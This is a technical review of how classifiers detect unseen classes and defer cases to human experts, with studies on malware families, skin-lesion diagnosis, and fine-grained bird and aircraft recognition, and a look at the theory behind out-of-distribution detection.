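Security companies sort malware into *families*, groups of related programs. In *BODMAS*, Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues collected 57,293 malicious Windows programs from 581 families, all seen by one company between August 2019 and September 2020. A new family is not an unseen class for a detector that only separates malware from harmless software, because "malware" is still the correct label, but a classifier that names the family has no correct label for it. Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues found that when new families appeared, detectors missed more malware and family classifiers became much less accurate.

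*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to detect when a malware classifier is going out of date, before its accuracy drops. It compares how well a program fits a family with how well that family's own training examples fit, whereas a classifier's probabilities show which known family fits best.

It needs a *non-conformity* score, a number that rises as a program looks less like a given family. Almost any classifier can supply one. For a random forest, it can be the share of trees that vote for the family, with the sign reversed. Transcend then computes a p-value for each family:

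p_k(*x*) = share of family *k*'s examples that are at least as non-conforming as *x*

Suppose 80% of the trees vote to assign a program to family A and 20% to family B. A wins the vote clearly, but its p-value is only 0.01 if just 2 of its 200 training examples received 80% of the votes or less. The p-value for B is 0 if every training example of B received more than 20%. Unlike probabilities, p-values don't have to add up to one, so both can be low and the program can fit neither family.

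Transcend calls the p-value of the chosen label its *credibility* and defines *confidence* as one minus the highest p-value of any other label. In this example, credibility is 0.01 and confidence is 1. The high confidence means only that the other families fit even worse than the chosen one, so this combination suggests an unseen family.

When non-conformity is based on tree votes, a program that every tree assigns to A has the lowest possible non-conformity. All of A's examples are then at least as non-conforming, so the program's p-value is 1. With this score, Transcend can detect an unseen family that gets somewhat fewer votes than usual, which a plain vote threshold might miss, but it cannot detect one that every tree assigns to the same wrong label. A score based on something other than the classifier's output could avoid this problem.

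### CADE: learning the distance

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, accept the idea of testing a program's fit to each family, but argue that the result depends heavily on how dissimilarity is measured. Each program in their Android data has 1,340 features after filtering, and ordinary distances become less informative with so many dimensions. Their system, CADE, learns a distance from the labeled training data.

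CADE uses an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which the first compresses an input to a few numbers and the second reconstructs the input from them. For the Android data it compresses 1,340 features to seven numbers. Let *x̂* be the reconstruction of *x*, and let *d_ij* be the distance between two compressed programs *i* and *j*. Set *y_ij* to 0 if they belong to the same family and 1 if they do not. Training minimizes the average of

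‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ[(1 − *y_ij*) *d_ij*² + *y_ij* max(0, *m* − *d_ij*)²]

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, which discourages the network from discarding information. The rest is the *contrastive loss*, which pulls members of the same family together and pushes members of different families apart until the distance between them is at least *m*. The researchers set *m* to 10 and λ to 0.1. At a distance of 3, two programs from the same family add 9 to the contrastive loss and two from different families add 49. At a distance of 10 or more, programs from different families add nothing.

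After training, each family should form a tight cluster. CADE then sets a limit for each cluster, using medians so that a few odd examples have little influence:

1. Compute the family's center, the average of its compressed training examples.
2. Measure each example's distance from the center, and take the median, *d̃*.
3. Compute the median absolute deviation, MAD = 1.4826 × median |*d* − *d̃*|.
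4. For a new program at distance *d* from the center, compute |*d* − *d̃*| / MAD.
5. Flag the program if this value exceeds 3.5 for every known family.

If a family has a median distance of 1.0 and a MAD of 0.2, a program more than 1.7 from its center counts as an outlier. For a looser family with a median of 2.0 and a MAD of 0.5, the limit is 3.75. Because the formula uses an absolute value, it also flags programs that are unusually close to the center (within 0.3 in the first family), although such programs are hardly novel.

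CADE ranks the flagged programs by distance from the nearest center, so that analysts can start with the most unusual ones. It also looks for a small set of features that explains the distance. To do this, it replaces some of the program's features with those of a typical member of the nearest family and checks how far the program moves toward that family's center. For a sample from FakeDoc, a family absent from training, it picked out 42 features, many of them related to sending and reading text messages. FakeDoc makes money by signing victims up for paid text-message services, so these features gave analysts a useful lead. The explanations were less successful for network intrusions, where replacing the selected features almost never moved an example inside a known class's limit.

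### What CADE caught

The main tests used eight families of Android malware and a network traffic dataset with one harmless class and three types of attack. Yang, Guo and colleagues left out one malware family or attack type at a time and looked for it in the test data. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of inspected examples that were truly unseen) and recall (the share of unseen examples found).

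| Detector | Android malware (F1) | Network traffic (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder without contrastive loss | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Transcend, using one network's probabilities | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| CADE | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Transcend scored above 0.99 when one type of attack was left out, but its best F1 on the malware family Iconosys was 0.63. An analyst using Transcend would have had to inspect about 350 programs to find nearly all the Iconosys samples, and more than half of those programs would have been irrelevant. With CADE, the analyst would have had to inspect only about 150, almost all of them Iconosys.

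These F1 scores are optimistic for a deployed system. Each is calculated as if the analyst works down the ranked list and stops where F1 is highest, but nobody can identify that point without knowing the true labels. The scores also depend on how common the unseen class is in the test data.

A larger test used 20,613 Windows programs from the security company Blue Hexagon. The researchers trained CADE on the most common families up to January 10, 2020, and tested it on all the malware that arrived in the following month.

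| Known families | Unseen families | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unseen families detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 165 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 161 |
| 10 | 160 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 153 |
| 15 | 155 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 140 |

Performance dropped with 15 known families, though Transcend did even worse, with an F1 of 0.76. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to changes in known families. Some new versions of known malware were farther from their old cluster than unseen families were, so they ranked higher on the list. An analyst who stopped before reaching too many of these new versions would leave a fifth of the unseen-family samples uninspected.

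The same problem appeared in the Android test when FakeInstaller was the unseen family. Finding all of its samples meant accepting 82% precision, because many programs from two known families were also flagged for looking unlike the few early examples available for training. These flags count as errors in the test, but a human may still want to see such programs. In a separate experiment, an older classifier that separated malware from harmless Android apps had an F1 of 0.70 on newer apps. Labeling 150 apps chosen by CADE and retraining raised this to 0.92, while 150 chosen by Transcend raised it only to 0.76.

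CADE mainly compares its learned distance with Transcend, which uses a single classifier's confidence, and with another distance-based detector. The comparison includes no ensemble, so it gives only indirect evidence about deferring when models disagree. The learned distance found unseen families that one network's confidence missed, even when Transcend compared that confidence with what was normal for the family. Several networks might have done better than one, as they did on the new bacteria.

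### Later tests of CADE

More recent studies have used CADE as a baseline and obtained weaker results from it. *Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder* (2025) tested it on the same eight Android families, again leaving out one at a time. CADE's F1 averaged 0.62, compared with 0.96 in the original study, and ranged from 0.87 for DroidKungFu to 0.38 for FakeDoc.

The mix of samples explains some of that range. The FakeDoc test had 132 unseen-family samples and 636 known-family samples, so even a modest false-alarm rate would lower precision sharply. Flagging every sample would give an F1 of 0.29 for FakeDoc and an average of about 0.53 over the eight families. By comparison, 0.62 is poor. The original scores came from the best stopping point on each list. A fixed threshold would normally give lower scores, but this alone may not explain such a large gap.

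The 2025 study's own method trains on triplets of programs instead of pairs. Each triplet has a reference program, another from the same family and one from a different family, and training requires the reference to be closer to the program from its own family than to the other one. The method averaged 0.78 with CADE's median-based threshold and 0.81 with clustering instead.

*FARM* (2026), another triplet method, reports an F1 of 0.77 for CADE on unseen malware families. In *SEED* (2026), which updates a malware detector over time with few new labels, CADE was competitive at finding malware from later, unseen tasks on one dataset, APIGraph, but did poorly on the others. All three studies proposed a competing method and may have tuned it more carefully than CADE. Still, their results make it doubtful that CADE would reach 0.96 on new data without careful tuning.

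A learned distance can also fail when an unseen family behaves like a known one. The test in *FARM* included vobfus, which behaves like two known families, fareit and zbot. The network often placed vobfus samples near those families, and the detector missed some of them.

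## Skin conditions missing from a diagnostic classifier

When a diagnostic system defers, a doctor examines the image instead. In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) ran a public challenge that tested whether skin-lesion classifiers could identify images that needed a doctor's review. Entrants received 25,331 training images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that removes glare from the skin. Each was labelled with one of eight diagnoses, including melanoma, ordinary moles (nevi) and basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. Of the 8,238 test images, 2,047 (about a quarter) belonged to a ninth category, "none of the others". Entrants knew about this category in advance, but ISIC supplied no examples of it.

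In *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data*, Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues (2020) describe the winning entry, an ensemble of networks with several designs and input sizes. They gave every network a ninth output and trained it on 353 pictures of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other harmless changes, found through a web search. They hoped the networks would assign anything outside the eight diagnoses to this broad class.

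The ensemble gave the ninth label to only 1.6% of the unknown images, or about 33, according to the organizers' analysis, *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis using dermoscopy* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022). Its AUROC was 0.775 for the unknown category and between 0.904 and 0.979 for the eight known diagnoses. The ninth output therefore tended to be higher for unknown images than for known ones, but it was seldom the highest of the nine. A separate, lower threshold for that output would have caught more unknown images, but with more false alarms.

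A second version, which also used the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, had an AUROC of only 0.612 for the unknown category. The web pictures lacked these details, and the networks seem to have learned that missing details indicate the unknown category. Gessert and colleagues had tried to prevent this by hiding some details at random during training.

The team still won because the challenge averaged recall over nine categories, so the unknown one counted for only a ninth of the score. The team scored 63.6%, compared with 72.5% in its own tests on the eight known diagnoses. A score of 72.5% on those eight and zero on the ninth would average 64.4%, so the unknown category explains nearly all of the drop.

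### Which diagnoses the unknown images received

Combalia and colleagues found that the 25 best algorithms, on average, labeled 11% of the unknown images as unknown, about what random guessing among nine labels would give. They also mislabeled 2% to 8% of the images of known conditions as unknown, depending on the diagnosis. To identify unknown images, some teams had trained a ninth class, while others had used the entropy of the prediction or allowed an image to belong to none of the eight known classes.

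The algorithms labeled 32.4% of the unknown images as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. In total, 47.1% received a cancer diagnosis, although most showed scars or harmless inflammation. If doctors had relied on these labels, many patients would have had unnecessary biopsies.

| Unknown images | Most common label | Share with that label | Share with any cancer label |
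|---|---|---|---|
| Scars | Basal cell carcinoma | 44% | 57% |
| Normal variants, such as dark patches | Melanoma | 31% | 53% |
| Inflammatory diseases | Basal cell carcinoma | 36% | 48% |
| Benign growths | Basal cell carcinoma | 28% | 39% |
| Infections | Benign keratosis | 18% | 30% |

Combalia and colleagues suggest that color explains many of these errors, since scars, inflamed skin and basal cell carcinomas are all mostly pink. Algorithms that rely on color could easily agree on a wrong label. But the averages don't show how often the algorithms gave the same image the same label, or how confident they were, so it is unclear how many of these images disagreement-based deferral would have caught.

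The organizers also asked 18 dermatologists to classify part of the test set. On average, the three best algorithms did better than the dermatologists at recognizing melanoma (70% against 62%) and basal cell carcinoma (91% against 70%). The dermatologists did better on the unknown category, recognizing 26% of those images as outside the eight diagnoses, compared with an average of 6% for all the algorithms and 1% for the three best.

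### Sixty-eight labels for rare conditions

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that also has added outputs for unfamiliar conditions, but these were trained on cases from real patients. The 14,427 cases came from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, where medical assistants photographed patients with ordinary digital cameras. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each became the known classes. The other 199 conditions were individually rare but together made up more than a fifth of the cases.

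The researchers divided the rare conditions into three non-overlapping groups, with 68 for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for the final test. Memorizing the 68 training conditions would not help a network on the test.

Each network has 94 outputs, one for each common condition and one for each rare training condition. The softmax probabilities still sum to one, but part of the total can now go to rare conditions. The outlier score is the sum of that part:

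p(out | *x*) = Σ p(*c* | *x*), over the 68 rare labels *c*

The training method, *hierarchical outlier detection*, penalizes errors at two levels. If *y* is the correct label and *g* is its group (common or rare), the loss for one case is

−log p(*y* | *x*) − λ log p(*g* | *x*)

The first term rewards probability on the exact diagnosis, and the second rewards probability anywhere in the right group. Suppose the network gives the correct rare label a probability of 0.2. If another 0.5 goes to other rare labels, the group probability is 0.7 and the second term, −log p(*g* | *x*), is 0.36. If the remaining 0.8 all goes to common conditions, the second term is 1.61. The first term is the same in both cases, so only the second penalizes the network more for mistaking a rare condition for a common one than for confusing two rare conditions.

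Adding up the probabilities of the rare labels to get an outlier score helps with a condition the network has never seen, because that condition may slightly resemble many of the rare training conditions without closely resembling any of them. If 20 rare labels each receive 0.03, the outlier score is 0.6 and the system can defer the case, even if a common condition has the highest single probability.

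The table compares this method with others on the 65 test conditions. All the single networks started from the same pretrained model.

| Method | AUROC on unseen conditions | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, no rare training cases | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance, no rare training cases | 0.681 | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.729 | 68.2% |
| One label for all rare conditions | 0.756 | 72.8% |
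| 68 rare labels, λ = 0 | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| 68 rare labels, λ = 0.1 | 0.794 | 74.0% |
| Five networks, 68 rare labels, λ = 0.1 | 0.816 | 75.6% |
| Five networks with mixed pretraining, λ = 0.1 | 0.830 | 76.3% |

*Outlier exposure* uses the same rare cases without adding any labels. It trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known conditions when given an outlier. The method barely improved on using no rare cases. Adding a single extra label worked better, and adding separate labels worked better still. Guha Roy and colleagues suggest that a single label has to cover too many different-looking conditions.

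The group term needs a small weight. With λ = 1, AUROC fell to 0.713 and accuracy on common conditions fell to 50.5%, probably because the network was learning little more than how to tell common conditions from rare ones. The method can also reduce accuracy at λ = 0.1. With three of the four kinds of pretraining that the researchers tried, networks with 68 rare labels diagnosed common conditions less accurately than networks with a single rare label.

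The novelty detector did worst. It uses Mahalanobis distance, which requires an estimate of how 512 features vary together, and the researchers think some conditions had too few cases for a reliable estimate.

### What the ensemble added

The ensemble averages its members' outlier scores, so the system can defer a case when all five members assign a probability of 0.7 to rare conditions. A rule based on disagreement would not defer that case, because the members agree completely.

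The rare labels accounted for most of the improvement. They raised AUROC from 0.721 to 0.794 in a single network, and using five networks raised it to 0.816. The researchers reached 0.830 by building an ensemble from a pool of 40 networks, adding one at a time whichever most improved detection on the 66 validation conditions. The resulting ensemble had three networks pretrained on a very large collection of everyday photographs and two pretrained on unlabeled skin images, which probably rely on different features.

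Guha Roy and colleagues measured how often pairs of networks gave different diagnoses, but only to describe the variety in the pool. Disagreement was highest between networks with different pretraining and lowest between those that differed only in the random starting weights of their last layers and the order of the training data. The researchers did not test deferring cases on which the networks disagreed, so the study does not show how many unseen conditions this would have caught.

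Even the best ensemble makes many errors. The researchers report a false positive rate of 61.4% at a true positive rate of 95%, but they don't state which group counts as positive. The 61.4% is therefore either the share of unseen conditions accepted as known (FPR@95) or the share of common cases sent to doctors to catch 95% of the unseen ones.

High-risk conditions were no harder to detect than lower-risk ones. The AUROC was 0.892 for high-risk conditions (those that can cause death or permanent impairment if untreated), 0.814 for medium-risk conditions and 0.833 for low-risk ones. However, the high-risk group had only 64 cases.

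### The cost of deferring and of not deferring

Guha Roy and colleagues also assigned a penalty to each outcome. The penalty is 1 for a wrong diagnosis, whether the patient's condition is common or unseen, and 0.5 for referring a common condition to a doctor. There is no penalty for a correct diagnosis or for referring an unseen condition. A dermatologist checked these values, which the researchers describe as rough approximations.

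The costs imply a rule for when to defer. Let *q* be the probability that the condition is unseen, and *a* the probability that the system's diagnosis is right if the condition is common. The expected costs are

diagnose: 1 − (1 − *q*)*a*

defer: 0.5(1 − *q*)

When *a* is 0.76, about the best ensemble's accuracy, deferring has a lower expected penalty once *q* exceeds about 21%. A system that follows this rule will defer many common conditions to catch the unseen ones. The ensemble's total penalty was lowest at a threshold that caught 92% of the unseen conditions.

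But that threshold depends on how common unseen conditions are. They made up 44% of the test set, about twice their share of the whole dataset. With the test set's mix, the penalty per case would be 0.28 for sending every patient to a doctor and 0.57 for diagnosing every patient. With the whole dataset's mix, the penalties would be about the same (0.39 and 0.40), so a clinic with that mix should choose a less cautious threshold.

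Every wrong diagnosis also carries the same penalty, although mistaking a scar for cancer may lead to a needless biopsy, while mistaking a cancer for something harmless may delay treatment. esanum's *Skin cancer detection apps disappoint in rare lesion recognition* describes a test of two models on 28 images of Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare and aggressive skin cancer. One model rated five of the images low-risk. The other never listed the disease among its five most likely diagnoses, possibly because the disease had not been included in its training.

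Setting no penalty for deferring an unseen condition assumes that the doctor handles it correctly. The dermatologists in the ISIC study recognized only about a quarter of the unknown images, but they had only the images to work from. In a clinic they could examine the patient and order a biopsy.

### When the training outliers are the wrong kind

Guha Roy's system and the ISIC winner both add extra labels instead of relying on disagreement among ensemble members. This worked moderately well for Guha Roy's system but failed for the ISIC winner, and a likely reason is the difference in the examples used for the extra labels. Guha Roy's rare conditions came from the same clinics and cameras as the common ones, so a network had to use the appearance of the skin to tell them apart. The ISIC team's examples came from the web, and its networks may have learned to recognize web pictures, much as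 they apparently learned to recognize missing patient details.

Guha Roy's AUROC rose from 0.731 with 17 rare training conditions to 0.774 with 34 and 0.794 with all 68. The number of cases also grew, from 230 to 1,111, so the experiment does not show whether the added conditions or the added cases mattered more. The signal from these training outliers transferred to other rare conditions photographed in the same way.

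In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) ran a more demanding test, using everyday ImageNet photographs as the training outliers for medical classifiers. Their system combines three classifiers, each with an extra outlier label, and a fourth that only separates medical images from outliers. In the retinal photograph task, it detected everyday pictures with an AUROC of 1.00. For eye diseases withheld from training, the AUROC was 0.60, and the system accepted 91% of the images as known (FPR@95). It had learned what a retina looks like, which does not help it detect an unseen retinal disease.

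The same happened with skin images, where outlier exposure with ImageNet photographs had an AUROC of 0.448 on withheld ISIC 2019 diagnoses, slightly worse than guessing. (Melanoma is listed as both known and withheld, probably by mistake.) Anudeep and Sundaresan's own system did better, but withheld diagnoses were still the hardest category in all their tests. Neither their study nor Guha Roy's compares everyday photographs with rare conditions as training outliers for the same classifier, so the difference between them is only suggestive.

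### The unknown images in 2026

Some researchers still leave out the unknown category. Alptekin, Dalkilic and Isik (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, tested an ensemble of three large networks on the official ISIC 2019 test set. They removed the 2,047 unknown images because their system has only eight labels, and reported a balanced accuracy of 65% on the remaining 6,191. The 2019 winner's score of 63.6% included the unknown category, and without it the winner would have averaged about 71%.

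*Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* (Ma, Han and Liu, 2026) keeps the unknown category. Its system labels an image "unknown" if the highest class probability is below 0.6. Like any such threshold, this misses confident errors. The main results come from a validation set rather than the official test set, so they do not show how well the threshold works on the unknown images.

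*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review from October 2026, cites the ISIC results and warns that a system may answer confidently when deferral would be safer. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* studied a skin-condition system in new clinics and found that a different mix of conditions was among the factors most strongly associated with poorer accuracy. It recommends adding unexpected conditions to the training data and retraining only the final layer, but someone must first identify those conditions.

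## Unseen birds and aircraft that resemble known ones

Related bird species or aircraft models may differ only in the shape of a bill or the length of a fuselage. A network can therefore give an unseen species or model features similar to those of known examples. The unseen class at (2.3, 0.3) in the two-class example also lay among known examples, and neither the ensemble nor the novelty detector caught it.

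### High-confidence false acceptance

Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, studied images from unseen classes that a classifier labels with high confidence. They divided 200 bird species into 100 known and 100 unseen classes, and 100 aircraft models into 50 known and 50 unseen. A third test, ImageNet-hard, has 500 known classes and 49,000 images from 980 unseen classes chosen to resemble known ones. They trained only a linear classifier, using features from a frozen DINOv2 image encoder.

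Their measure, *high-confidence false acceptance*, is the share of unseen images that the system accepts as known, calculated only over those to which the classifier gives a known label with a probability of at least 0.9. A screening system that sends only low-confidence cases to a human would act on these mistakes without review.

With a threshold on the highest probability, the system accepted 16.3% of all unseen birds and 44.2% of the high-confidence ones, meaning those that reached 0.9. Both percentages count the same accepted birds, because the threshold was above 0.9. Of 1,000 unseen birds, about 370 would reach 0.9, and 163 of those would pass the threshold.

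A stronger encoder did not remove the problem. On aircraft, replacing the older ResNet-50 with DINOv2 raised known accuracy, the share of known images that the system both accepts and labels correctly, from 10.1% to 49.5%. High-confidence false acceptance also rose, from 48.4% to 86.9%. Softmax only compares the known labels with one another, so better features can make a classifier more certain about which known aircraft an unseen one most resembles. However, Chen and colleagues do not report how many unseen aircraft reached 0.9 with the older encoder, so it is unclear how many more mistakes the rise represents.

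### Checking the evidence for one class

Chen and colleagues propose a different test, called EGUR-A. The classifier suggests its most likely label, and EGUR-A checks whether the image has enough evidence to belong to that particular class. It makes four local checks in the encoder's features:

- *Support*: how close the image is to its nearest training examples of the suggested class, compared with what is normal for that class.
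- *Uniqueness*: whether it is clearly closer to those examples than to the examples of any other class.
- *Local consistency*: what share of its nearest neighbors belong to the suggested class.
- *Prototype advantage*: whether it is clearly closer to the center of the suggested class than to any other center.

Each check gives a strength between 0 and 1, and the *local risk* is one minus the lowest strength, so a good result on one check cannot make up for a failure on another. For example, strengths of 0.7, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.4 give a local risk of 0.9, whereas using their average would give 0.5.

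An image can pass all four checks and still contain something unusual, so EGUR-A also computes a *residual risk*. It finds the main directions in which the features of known images vary, and measures how much of the new image's features lies outside them. The final score combines the two:

risk = α × local risk + (1 − α) × residual risk

With α = 0.8 and a residual risk of 0.3, the image above would have a risk of 0.78. The system accepts the suggested label if the risk is below a threshold set on known images.

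The weight α also comes from known images. It is 0.2 if the residual risk varies less across them, relative to its average, than the local risk does. Otherwise, EGUR-A finds the α that gives the highest known accuracy and lowers it by 0.2. This gave 0.8 for birds, 0.6 for aircraft and 0.2 for ImageNet-hard. Chen and colleagues justify the reduction partly by its effect on unseen aircraft, so results on unseen classes influenced the rule's design even though the rule does not use them. Still, the rule selected the best of the five weights on a held-out collection of cars.

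### Results at equal rejection rates

Any system can accept fewer unseen images by rejecting more images overall, so Chen and colleagues adjusted the other methods' thresholds until each method rejected as many known images as EGUR-A did. The table gives high-confidence false acceptance. ViM is an earlier method that combines a residual with the classifier's raw scores.

| Method | Birds | Aircraft | ImageNet-hard |
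|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 26.1% | 32.6% | 84.7% |
| Energy | 33.3% | 46.6% | 44.1% |
| ViM | 24.6% | 9.7% | 36.0% |
| Local evidence alone | 19.6% | 22.8% | 51.0% |
| Residual evidence alone | 33.8% | 7.0% | 32.3% |
| EGUR-A | 19.8% | 7.1% | 33.6% |
| *Known images rejected* | *41%* | *70%* | *24%* |

(Local evidence alone rejected slightly more known images on the last two collections, 72% and 25%.)

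Local evidence alone did about as well as the combination on the bird collection, and residual evidence alone did about as well on the other two. The advantage of combining them is that an operator does not have to know in advance which kind will work.

But EGUR-A rejects most images of known aircraft. Of 1,000, it would send 698 to a human, label 270 correctly and mislabel 32. Much of its apparent improvement comes from rejecting more images. At its original threshold, the highest-probability method rejected 23.8% of known birds and had a high-confidence false acceptance rate of 44.2%. Raising its rejection rate to 41% lowered false acceptance to 26.1%, only a little above EGUR-A's 19.8%.

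EGUR-A can also be the worse choice if every accepted unseen image is equally harmful. At the same rejection rate, it accepted 11.6% of all unseen birds, while the highest-probability method accepted 9.7%. That method accepts only very confident predictions, but EGUR-A also accepts some less confident ones if the evidence looks good. The two methods make different mistakes even on high-confidence birds. EGUR-A rejected 189 of the 281 that the other method accepted, but accepted about 120 that the other method rejected.

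### Five networks and closely related species

Chen and colleagues tested single classifiers, so their study does not measure how often the members of an ensemble agree on an unseen bird. Their measure, high-confidence false acceptance, could be used for this. If five members give a label an average probability of at least 0.9, each must give it at least 0.5, so all five must give it their highest probability. The measure would therefore count only mistakes that all five members make.

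Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) ran the closest existing test in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*. They trained networks from scratch on 745 bird species, so no earlier training had included the unseen classes. They grouped the unseen classes by how distantly each was related to the known birds, from species in the same genus to plants and fungi. For each group they compared three scores: disagreement among five networks, distance to the nearest training image, and the highest raw score, averaged over the five networks.

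For unseen birds in the same genus as a known one, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.670, compared with 0.641 for a novelty detector based on nearest-neighbor distance and 0.701 for the highest raw score. The order was the same for insects, at 0.746, 0.726 and 0.780. Neither disagreement nor the novelty detector worked well on the closest relatives. Disagreement was the best of the three only for plants and fungi, the most distant group. Lang and colleagues call the problem with close relatives the "familiarity trap". They do not report how often all five networks confidently chose the same wrong species.

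Slightly altered copies of a single network have a similar weakness. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a trained network's weights several times and measured how far the copies' average prediction moved from the original one. On industrial data, the size of this change separated known from unseen inputs when the classes did not overlap, but not clearly when they did. Unexpectedly, predictions moved more for known inputs than for unseen ones, so a rule that deferred the inputs with the largest changes would have deferred the wrong ones.

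### Why better classifiers can still reject unseen classes better

The aircraft result seems to contradict *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021), which found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes are also better at detecting unseen ones. Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95 across several standard image collections and three training methods. Some of that correlation may reflect differences between the collections, since handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to distinguish from unseen digits.

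Comparisons within one collection are more convincing. Vaze and colleagues trained the same type of network for longer on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, with more varied image alterations and less extreme target probabilities. AUROC, with the highest probability as the score, rose from 0.577 to 0.827. They also tested ready-made ImageNet networks on 1,000 unseen classes that were closely related to the known ones and 1,000 that were not. Across many network designs, the correlation was 0.88 on the close classes and 0.63 on the distant ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 on both.

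Both findings can hold, partly because AUROC includes every unseen image, while high-confidence false acceptance includes only those with a confidence of at least 0.9. Suppose the acceptance threshold is 0.95. One network gives 200 of 1,000 unseen birds a confidence of at least 0.9, and 80 of them pass the threshold. A better network gives 60 birds a confidence that high, and 48 pass. The better network accepts fewer unseen birds, but its high-confidence false acceptance is 80%, compared with 40% for the first network.

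The bird results suggest that a network can have a reasonable AUROC and still make confident mistakes. Vaze and colleagues' network averages an AUROC of about 0.82 over all 100 unseen species when using the highest raw score. Chen and colleagues' classifier reached 0.836 on the same split. Yet at its original threshold, it accepted 62% of the unseen birds that reached 0.9.

For aircraft, the training probably matters as well. Vaze and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on known aircraft, so it could learn features that distinguish one aircraft model from another. Their AUROC averages about 0.86, while Chen and colleagues got only 0.565 using the same scoring rule with frozen DINOv2 features. Chen and colleagues' results don't test the correlation directly either, because they report no AUROC for ResNet-50, one of their two encoders.

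Vaze and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the correlation. They argue that a more accurate classifier is likely to be better *calibrated*, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, so its confidence should be low when it is likely to be wrong. This explanation covers only part of the problem, because calibration on known classes does not constrain confidence on unseen ones. In the two-class example, the exact probabilities are perfectly calibrated for A and B, but they give B a probability close to 1 for the unseen class at (2.3, 0.3).

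Accuracy and detection can also move in opposite directions. Lang and colleagues trained an encoder to identify a bird's species while penalizing features that reveal its genus, family or order, so that the network would rely on what is specific to each species. As they increased the penalty, detection of unseen species in the same genus improved while accuracy on known species fell, until the penalty became so strong that detection fell too. A moderate penalty raised the five-network AUROC from 0.701 to 0.727 with almost no change in a single network's accuracy, but it did not improve detection when the score was disagreement among the networks.

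### The familiarity hypothesis

Why would a classifier trained only on known classes detect unseen ones at all? Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that it notices the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. The raw score for label *k* is a weighted sum of the network's features:

*z_k* = Σ_j *w_kj* *f_j*

An unseen object usually activates fewer of the features that support any known label, so its highest raw score is low. In a network trained on six classes of small photographs, images from known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, and images from unseen classes activated about six.

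To test the idea, Dietterich and Guyer blurred the main object in each picture and recorded which features changed, to find those that respond to the object. They then looked at why unseen objects had lower raw scores. In the image whose top score was lowest, features that respond to the object accounted for a drop of about 7.5 points. Of this, 6.2 points came from features that normally support the label but were weaker than usual. Such features also explained nearly all the variation between unseen images.

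The hypothesis led to three predictions, and the results agreed with each:

- The highest raw score should detect unseen classes better than Mahalanobis distance, which also counts features irrelevant to the suggested label. On CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were 0.883 and 0.597.
- Hiding a known object should make it look unfamiliar. When the researchers blurred the known objects, AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540.
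- Training on additional classes should produce more specific features. With ten known classes from CIFAR-100 and ten unseen ones, adding the other 80 classes to the training raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score still used only the ten known labels.

Another possible explanation for the third result is that the network was trained on nine times as many classes and far more images. But the hypothesis explains why close relatives are difficult. A bird with nearly all the features of a nighthawk produces a high score for "nighthawk", and one unfamiliar marking does little to lower it. For the same reason, a picture that contains both a known and an unseen object can look entirely familiar.

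It also suggests a limit for ensembles. Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from measuring uncertainty over the same familiar features, and think the members would need to learn different features to do much better. The bird results are consistent with this, since going from one network to five raised AUROC only from 0.680 to 0.701 when the highest raw score was used as the measure.

Looking for unfamiliar features can sometimes work better, as it did with aircraft. At equal rejection rates, a threshold on the highest raw score accepted 47.2% of high-confidence unseen aircraft, while residual evidence accepted 7.0%. The difference may come from the encoder. Dietterich and Guyer studied networks trained on labeled classes, whereas DINOv2 learned from a much wider range of images and may represent details that the known aircraft lack.

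### What can be learned from known classes alone

A better score might still solve the problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any algorithm can reliably learn to detect unseen classes from training data that contains only known ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the theory in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

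They call detection learnable if an algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training set grows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every combination of known and unseen classes under consideration. Let α now be the share of inputs from unseen classes, R_in(*h*) the error of classifier *h* on known classes and R_out(*h*) its error on unseen ones. If α can take any value, detection is learnable only if

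min_h [(1 − α) R_in(*h*) + α R_out(*h*)] = (1 − α) min_h R_in(*h*) + α min_h R_out(*h*)

This means that some classifier must be able to do as well as possible on known and unseen inputs at the same time, which is impossible when the two overlap. Suppose the system cannot tell 10% of known birds from 20% of unseen birds. If α is the share of all birds that are unseen, accepting these lookalikes adds 0.2α to the error, and rejecting them adds 0.1(1 − α). Accepting is better only if α is less than a third. But the training data contains no unseen birds, so the algorithm cannot estimate α or even detect the overlap.

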